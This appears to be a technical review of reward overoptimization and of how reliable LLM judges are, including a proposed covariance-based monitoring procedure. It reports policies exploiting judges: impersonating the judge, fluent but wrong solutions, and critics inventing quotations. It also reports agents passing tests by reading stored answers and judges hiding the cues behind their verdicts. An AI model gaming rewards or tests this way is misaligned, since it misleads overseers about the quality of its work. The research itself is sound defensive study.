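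Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for proxies of every size, and only $\beta$ differed. Small and large reward models therefore look about equally good early in training, so a short trial run would give little indication of which one would still work well in a long run.

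More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

At any given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores than policies trained without one. The penalty only made the policy stop diverging sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The result is compatible with the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a penalty prevented a large loss, because stopping early would have prevented that loss too.

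These curves describe how a small model fails to imitate a larger one with the same architecture. If the gold model overvalues length or a confident tone, the setup counts those traits as quality, so the curves probably understate the damage a human expert would see.

### How the useful budget grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one from a simple model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). In the model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a random share $p$ of the responses suits each prompt. The policy learns about the rewards only from $M$ pairwise comparisons. Two separate limits apply to its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy.

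One limit comes from the divergence. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of the starting policy satisfies, for any $t>0$,

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the square root in Gao and colleagues' curves.

The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Even a perfect ranking of those responses only lets it pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. Combining the limits gives

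$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Divergence beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ nats therefore can't raise the achievable gain. If 1% of responses suit a prompt, 100,000 comparisons support a budget of 7.6 nats and a million support 9.9. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats and raises the maximum gain by only 14%. Aouad and colleagues constructed cases that come within a constant factor of this limit, so it can't be lowered by more than that factor.

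Developers have no obvious way to measure $p$ in a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. It gives the point where more divergence stops helping, which is not necessarily where it starts to harm. In the constructed cases, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers expected quality. Optimization lowers expected quality only if the proxy's errors eventually make the covariance between score and quality negative.

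To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-n achieved its highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, this peak score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2=0.992$), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the two larger proxies. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse for every proxy. The experiments support steeply diminishing returns from preference data, at least for selection among existing responses, since they did not include training policies against the proxies.

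### Small policies against judges with no answer key

A language model used as a judge without further training has no preference dataset to enlarge. Wang studied how reliable such judges remain on school mathematics when policies are trained against them and the judges don't see the correct answers. Wang trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges in 12 combinations, for 150 to 250 steps each, and tested the models on 200 held-out problems.

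Two measures describe the judge. Its AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang measured it before training. The fooled fraction measures what happened afterwards:

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. A fooled fraction of 0 means that the judge accepts wrong solutions no more often than before, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. The table gives the average for steps 101 to 150, which Wang calls the plateau. Accuracy and acceptance are percentages of the held-out problems at the start and at step 150:

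| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accuracy | Acceptance | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33 → 30 | 60 → 88 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 | 0.65 |
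| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33 → 11 | 60 → 91 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 61 → 47 | – | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 61 → 44 | 65 → 93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang logged it. Accuracy stayed flat under the strongest judge and fell under the weaker ones, and it never rose by more than 4 points on average in any combination. In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimization helps at first, but Wang's results show no detectable early benefit.

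The training statistics looked better than the held-out results. The share of correct solutions the policies wrote during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, for instance from 24% to 39% for the 0.5B policy under Qwen2.5-3B. During training, a policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities, while the held-out test always took the most likely token. Wang checked four of the rising combinations and found that the policies had mostly become less random. Their sampled solutions had moved closer to the ones that were already most likely, which were no more accurate than before.

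The flat accuracy could mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach anything, so Wang repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge was the cause of that policy's flat accuracy. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence against that judge. The recipe doesn't explain the 0.5B policy's steep falls under weak judges, however, because its accuracy hardly changed when the reward was correct answers.

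Wrong solutions that fooled a judge were usually shorter than those that didn't (124 tokens against 146 under Qwen2.5-3B, for example), so the policies were not winning acceptance by padding. The cue in these runs was the fluent, confident look of a competent solution, which is much harder to measure and correct for than length. In a sample of 220, the first error was most often a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). One solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it.

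Judges with a higher initial AUC were generally fooled less. The correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14 that is probably too narrow because the 12 combinations share judges and policies. AUC also leaves much of the difference between judges unexplained. OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B started with almost the same AUC, but their fooled fractions were 0.85 and 0.67. A good AUC does not guarantee safety either, since even the best judge went from accepting 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong solutions to accepting 47%.

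These results come from one task and one prompt, with two to four runs per combination, no KL penalty, and judges that answered yes or no without reasoning first. The policies are tiny by current standards.

### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

A strong judge might resist being fooled because it is good at the task, or because it is better at the task than the policy is. This matters for supervising future models, because a judge that relies on being better than the policy becomes easier to fool with every improvement in the policy, while one that relies only on its own skill does not.

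In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write that reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", the model being trained. They trained a model of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 67% and soon overtook it. Its accuracy then peaked and fell while its reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

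When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the policy learned to exploit it faster. But weakening only the judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap between its skill and the policy's, so either could explain the result.

Wang's design can separate them better because it pairs the same judges with different policies. He measured the judge's advantage as the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy (2.40) than Qwen2.5-7B had over the 1.5B policy (1.49). Yet the 0.5B policy reached a fooled fraction of one half after about 26 steps with the 3B judge, while the 1.5B policy took about 90 with the 7B judge. If the size of the advantage determined the speed, the 3B judge should have taken longer to fool. A second pair of judge-policy combinations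 showed the same pattern less strongly.

These pairs count against the gap explanation, but 12 combinations are too few to separate it statistically from the judge explanation. Wang also tested the gap explanation mostly with judges at least as large as the policy, where the gap is least likely to matter. The one smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was barely weaker than its policy, solving 58.5% of problems against the policy's 61%. Kenton and colleagues' experiment better represents a weaker judge supervising a stronger policy, but it did not vary the policy.

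Studies disagree on whether larger policies overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with two conflicting results. Pan and colleagues' more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, while Rafailov and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than their 1-billion-parameter one. A plausible explanation for the last result is that in DPO the policy itself defines the implicit reward, so a larger policy also comes with a better judge.

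Improving the judge seems to help even when it is already larger than the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using judges with up to 14 billion parameters. They measured quality with a fixed 32B judge they had trained on readers' votes. Increasing the judge's size beyond 4B still improved a 4B policy's stories, at least when the judges gave their verdicts directly.

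The judges that did best on a fixed test set were often not the best to train against. At every model size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories than judges that answered directly. But when Raychev and colleagues used the 4B versions as rewards for a 4B policy, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise wins) and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at 961. Direct judges led to higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. Some of their advantage may be an artefact, because the 32B reference judge also answers directly and was trained the same way, so it could share their preferences. A follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

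The judge's skill probably matters whatever the policy, and the gap in skill between them may begin to matter once the policy is stronger than the judge. But a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is only a rough indicator of whether it has the skill it needs during training.

### More convincing, not more correct

In Wang's experiments, the judge scored how plausible a solution looked. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge inevitably does this when it looks at a proposed answer without working out its own. Zhou had a Qwen3-4B model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and then learn to prefer the ones it had accepted. The required answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

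The judge's overstatement follows from simple bookkeeping. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

$$\text{acceptance}-a=(1-a)f-am\le 1-a$$

A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong. With accuracy at 20%, the overstatement was 74 points out of about 80 possible. When the model could reason step by step, accuracy was 84%, and the overstatement was 9 points out of a possible 16.

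This makes easy tasks look safer than they are. In the step-by-step setting, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, and the overstatement was small only because there were few wrong answers to accept. Developers mostly want a judge for tasks where the policy still has a lot to learn, and on those tasks the limit allows much more overstatement.

Adding other judges offered only limited protection. Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to judges from the Llama and Gemma families and to larger Qwen models, and all of them accepted more of the wrong answers after training than before. A panel of judges from three families that required a unanimous vote still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. If all the judges respond to plausibility, making a wrong answer more plausible helps it pass each of them. Wang found weaker transfer. Solutions that fooled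 the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the 3B and 7B judges partly fooled it. A panel may therefore catch crude tricks that exploit one weak judge but miss subtler errors.

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge solve the problem instead of rating an answer. When the judge was only told to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so $f$ can't exceed the judge's own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. With this procedure as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout self-play.

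The remedy requires a short final answer to compare and a judge that can solve the problem. A judge that can't solve it rejects correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the policy isn't rewarded for solving problems the judge can't. Zhou's judge had an advantage over the policy because the policy had to answer without reasoning.

### Giving the judge the correct answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, so a wrong answer gains much less from sounding plausible. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions in a few words. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response. On one benchmark, Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 21% to 34% for a 7B policy and from 35% to 50% for a 72B policy. The 72B policy was the same size as its judge and came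 from the same series, so the judge had no obvious advantage in knowledge, but it didn't need one because it was given the correct answer.

Because the same model had judged both the training and the test answers, Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. They also compared five other judges with the human verdicts:

| Judge | Agreement before | Agreement after |
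|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (training judge) | 89% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 96% |

Agreement with people rose for four of the six judges, including the one the policies had trained against. If the policies had learned to exploit that judge, its agreement should have fallen. The judges disagreed with people only by rejecting answers that people accepted, never by accepting wrong ones.

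The samples are small, so chance could explain the training judge's increase from 89% to 95%. The sample from after training contained only 36 wrong answers, and zero mistakes in 36 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%. Even 8% is far below the 47% to 99% of wrong solutions that Wang's judges accepted after training. The response format probably also contributed to the difference, because an answer of a few words leaves little room for persuasion.

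Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's mistakes about short answers affect questions that the model being trained has not seen in training. In 814 runs, they trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

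Judges' mistakes about individual answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded the wrong answers of the model they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The model had memorized each rewarded error as the answer to a particular question.

When a judge rejects correct answers to one kind of question, the model trained on its verdicts can learn to refuse that whole kind of question. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it could name before, though none of these questions appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model gave the right capital for 94% of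 them. To confirm the cause, they took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. The refusal rate was 5% with all 12 accepted and 90% with all 12 rejected. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem, and a majority vote of five judges did not prevent it. Models trained with a judge that saw the reference answer refused none of the questions about former capitals.

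Preferences about the form of an answer also carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded longer answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This may explain why surface cues are such a problem in training, since a policy can use what it learned about length or tone on any question, whereas a rewarded factual error helps it only when the same question comes up again. Wang's policies probably learned something similarly general, since acceptance rose on problems they had never seen.

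### Adding a critic

Reference answers exist only where someone already knows the answer. Debate training instead gives the judge an opposing argument, so that it can check a specific objection rather than search the whole solution for mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one copy of the policy writes a solution, another writes a short critique of it, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The solver gets reward $r$ and the critic gets $1-r$, so the solver is rewarded for a wrong solution only if the critic fails to expose it.

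With the critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and actual correctness stayed stable for much longer than without one. Accuracy reached its peak and stayed near it:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The higher peak recovers 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall. Some of this stability may come from slower learning, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters for the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

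A critique alone was less effective with the weakened judge, but letting the solver reply almost restored the accuracy reached with the standard judge. The participants did not become more honest. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

Other changes to the judge's task gave worse results. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking than showing it one, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Numbering the steps, which should make a solution easier to check, lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

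Debate can fail because of the same surface cues it is meant to counter. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured verbose critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. According to Kenton and colleagues, concurrent work by Wells and colleagues with a different model found that debate improved accuracy but worsened reward hacking, as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

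## When a heuristic judge can be tolerated

Reference answers, critics and judges that solve the problem themselves all require more resources than a plain verdict, and some of them can't be used for many tasks, so developers will keep using judges that rely partly on surface cues. What such a judge has to get right depends on how developers use its score.

### Comparing fixed outputs

When a judge compares the finished outputs of two systems, its bias does no harm if it affects both systems equally. The difference between their average scores has three parts:

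$$\bar S_A-\bar S_B=(\bar Q_A-\bar Q_B)+(b_A-b_B)+\text{noise}$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a system's average quality on the judge's scale, and $b$ is how much the judge overrates that system's outputs on average. Adding prompts shrinks the noise but leaves the difference in bias unchanged. E-rater overrates GRE essays from China, which would not matter when comparing Chinese applicants with each other but does when comparing them with everyone else. A team can check for a difference in bias by having people grade a random sample of each system's outputs and comparing how much the judge overrates each system.

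Teams more often report how frequently the judge agrees with human labels, and a judge can achieve much of that agreement by following surface cues. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors to guess which of two responses the labels favoured from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, and 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. RewardBench's designers had tried to stop longer responses from having an advantage, and the shorter response is now the right choice in 59.7% of its pairs. The predictors did worst on RM-Bench, which presents every pair in several styles, where they matched 54.7% of the labels.

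Each predictor learned from the same set of labels it was tested on, and the few that Chen and colleagues could test on another set did much worse there. Some of the 67.4% may also be legitimate, since people can prefer a longer answer for what it contains. Even so, a judge that agrees with 70% of MT-Bench's votes has shown little ability beyond reading surface form. A more informative report would give the judge's lead over a surface-only predictor and the rate at which people agree with each other.

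Chen and colleagues also edited text to test directly how well judges detect scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. A good judge should change its verdict only when an edit changes whether the claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a drug may reduce pain in adults over 60. Changing "adults over 60" to "adults" makes the claim broader, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. The irrelevant edits changed formatting, tone or word order. Three people labelled the edits independently, and the test kept only those that a majority agreed had the intended effect. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off so that every judge ignored at least 90% of the irrelevant edits.

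| Judge | Keeps verdict after irrelevant edit | Changes verdict after wider scope | Changes verdict after stronger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
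| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

Llama 4 Scout would be one of the best judges by the first column alone, but its verdict changed for fewer than one in ten of the edits that mattered. A judge that always returned the same verdict would score 100% in that column. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21% of the time on average, so most of these judges would rarely penalize a policy for dropping its hedges.

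These are mostly small, cheap models, and larger ones may do better. The high scores in the first column also don't show that the judges are free of length bias, because Chen and colleagues dropped the edits that added words. The annotators could not agree on whether the extra words left a claim unchanged.

Some teams try to avoid collecting gold labels by using reliability statistics from educational testing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists and calculated a common one, KR-20, which measures how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for perfectly correct ones. In simulations, the same judge error rate gave values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality, so KR-20 reflects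 the answers at least as much as the judge.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more useful. It wrongly credited 10.4% of the items that an answer lacked and missed 0.1% of those it contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a team would know which lines to rewrite.

### Whether explanations reveal the cues

A judge's explanations can omit the cues it relies on. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) attached false labels to pairs of answers. When the labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o picked the first in 72% of pairs. With the labels swapped, it picked the first in 42%. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any explanation. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

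Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label, including the writer's education. Most judges still almost never mentioned the labels. On creative writing, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and none of its explanations mentioned a date. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

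Some of the shift is defensible, since a factual explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but leaving the date out of the stated reasons is harder to defend. All of these judges are now old, the prompt asked for only a brief reason, and an attached label is a different kind of cue from length or layout. Still, a team that looks for bias by reading explanations could easily miss this effect, and swapping the cue and counting the changed verdicts takes little more work.

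### Best-of-n selection

To choose among several answers to one prompt, a judge has to rank those answers correctly. It can fail completely at this and still have a high correlation with quality across a dataset. In this example, a judge scores four answers to an easy question and four to a hard one:

| Question | Quality of the four answers | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, 8, 10, 10 | 7, 9, 7, 9 |
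| Hard | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.9 across all eight answers but zero within each question, because the scores reflect how hard the question is and not how good the answer is. On the easy question, the two answers the judge scores highest have qualities of 8 and 10, so picking one of them at random gives an average quality of 9, the same as picking at random from all four.

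In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a milder version of this in 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four comparable responses each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

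Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes $0.27\times\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\approx0.06$ to the overall correlation, and differences between prompts contribute the other 0.41. If the judge had chosen at random among the responses to each prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

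Easy test cases can also hide the problem. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement the judge achieved rose to 67%, but the judge was no better at choosing among the good responses.

Ties were part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 values on its scale from 0 to 100, and 67% of pairs tied. Asking it to compare two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on a set of 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. That set included some easy pairs, and the advantage disappeared when Landesberg compared all pairs among four responses on a fixed token budget.

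Landesberg estimates that a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4 is enough for a judge choosing among four responses to achieve half of the possible improvement. Results for five other judges roughly fit this. Claude Sonnet 4, with a correlation of 0.42, achieved 48%, and GPT-5.2, with 0.70, achieved 69%. The reference labels are imperfect scores from an earlier project, so these figures are a rough guide. In the most realistic test, which had just 24 prompts and took all responses from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but selection achieved only 2% of the possible improvement.

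Landesberg considers overall correlation acceptable for ranking whole models. This seems too generous if all the models answer the same prompts, because prompt difficulty then cancels out of the comparison. Unlike best-of-n, which relies on each choice separately, a leaderboard averages thousands of small within-prompt differences, so it can work with a weak judge as long as the judge isn't biased towards one model's style.

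The most direct check is to have people grade the judge's pick and a randomly chosen response for each of a few hundred prompts, without telling them which is which. The judge should pick from the same number of responses, $n$, as in the application, since selection that helps when $n$ is small can do harm when $n$ is large.

### Prompt optimization

An optimizer that rewrites prompts can find what a judge scores highly without being given that information, as in the earlier case of the vocabulary the judge favored. That case comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's account of running prompt-optimization loops for several months, mainly on contract and compliance review.

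Wahi then tried to repair a judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories on a five-point scale, and Wahi counted how often it matched the reference score exactly:

| Round | Change | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% |
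| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% |

Wahi concludes that advice to a judge eventually stops improving its results and that constraints on its output work better. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence for the second is weak. In 54 directories, the six results correspond to 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28 matches, so the final version beat the original by three directories. A model had also written the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

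*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reports a contrary result on whether the verdict or the explanation should come first. Policies trained with verdict-first judges did best in 12 of 16 comparisons, and those trained with explanation-first judges did best in three. One possible reason is that a weak judge's mistaken explanation leads it to a wrong verdict. The two results come from different tasks and models, so neither establishes a general rule.

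Some of Wahi's failures had little to do with the judge's preferences. In one, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any scores, so the software filled in a default of 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's scores had been. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken prompt.

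In another example, agents found stored answers in their workspace and passed all 47 cases of a contract test. Without access to the files, they passed 68.1%. A badly written case exposed them, because no honest agent could pass it. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Holding some cases back is the standard protection against overfitting. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, which Wahi treats as good evidence that the gain was real. But on 19 cases, 10.5 points is a net gain of two passes. And if the same judge scores the held-out cases, they can't reveal that a prompt exploits the judge, because the vocabulary it rewards works just as well on new cases.

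Prompt optimization is safe only if the judge prefers the winning prompt because its responses are better. A team can check this by having people compare responses from the old and new prompts blind, on cases not used in the optimization. If the new prompt's true win rate is 60%, about 150 comparisons give an 80% chance of showing that it wins more than half the time (with a one-sided 5% test). The team can also read the new prompt, an advantage over reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights instead.

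In about 50 rounds of optimization described by Wahi, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed a language model's review and then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The account comes from one practitioner using one family of models, mostly with single runs, on systems that outsiders cannot inspect, so it is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do.

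### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the judge has to remain a good guide to responses that did not exist when it was tested, and accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor measure of this. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 were not consistently more accurate than judges that answered true or false, but they produced better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. This is probably because finer ratings left fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores.

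The covariance identity suggests a more relevant measurement. Further optimization improves quality as long as the judge's score and quality vary together among the current policy's responses to the same prompt. A team could monitor this as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the team draws new prompts at random and has the current policy write two responses to each.
2. People, or another trusted source, grade the quality of every response without seeing the judge's scores.
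3. The team estimates the covariance between score $s$ and quality $q$ from the $n$ pairs:

$$\hat C=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_{i1}-s_{i2})(q_{i1}-q_{i2})$$

4. Training continues only while the evidence shows that the covariance is positive.

Length, the number of list items or a measure of confidence can replace the score in this formula to show which cue has stopped tracking quality. But the decision to stop should depend on the whole score, because a judge can compensate for one bad cue with other information.

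The number of pairs depends on the within-prompt correlation $\rho$. If scores and quality are roughly normal, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. An 80% chance of establishing the sign with a one-sided 5% test then requires

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\rho}\right)^2\approx\frac{6.2}{\rho^2}$$

| True correlation (positive or negative) | Pairs needed | Responses to grade |
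|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69 | 138 |
| 0.2 | 155 | 310 |
| 0.1 | 620 | 1,240 |
| 0.05 | 2,470 | 4,940 |

The correlation is zero at the moment it changes sign, so no sample can detect that moment. A team can detect the change only after the correlation has fallen some way below zero.

The formula also underestimates the number of pairs needed when a few bad responses cause most of the damage. In the three-answer example, it takes 30 pairs to establish the positive sign at a pressure of 1 and 75 to establish the negative sign at 2. Just before the peak, at 1.5, it takes about 1,100 pairs, while the formula gives about 340. Rare padded answers make the products in the covariance vary far more than they would in normally distributed data, so tripling the formula's figure is a sensible precaution.

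Grades work better than simple preferences for checking a judge against gold labels. With a true correlation of 0.2, the judge and the gold labels agree on the better response in 56% of pairs. Showing that this agreement rate exceeds half takes about 375 pairs, compared with 155 when using grades. Agreement can also stay above half after the covariance has turned negative, as in the three-answer example.

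Using a different prompt for each pair keeps the pairs independent. In Zhu's data, the judge's errors clustered by question, which widened the 95% interval for its error rate to 2.6–6.9%. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would have given about 3.7–5.7%. Extra responses to the same few questions would therefore have added less information than the same number of responses to new questions.

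A stopping rule should allow for unclear results. If the true correlation is 0.2 and a team grades 155 pairs at each check, one check in five will fail to show that the correlation is positive. A team that stopped at the first such failure would end 89% of healthy runs within ten checks. It could instead continue when the estimate is clearly positive, stop when it is clearly negative, and pause to grade more pairs when it is neither. If the result is still unclear after a preset maximum, the team should stop and return to the checkpoint with the best average gold score. Because luck partly determines which checkpoint scores best, the team should estimate that checkpoint's quality again on new prompts.

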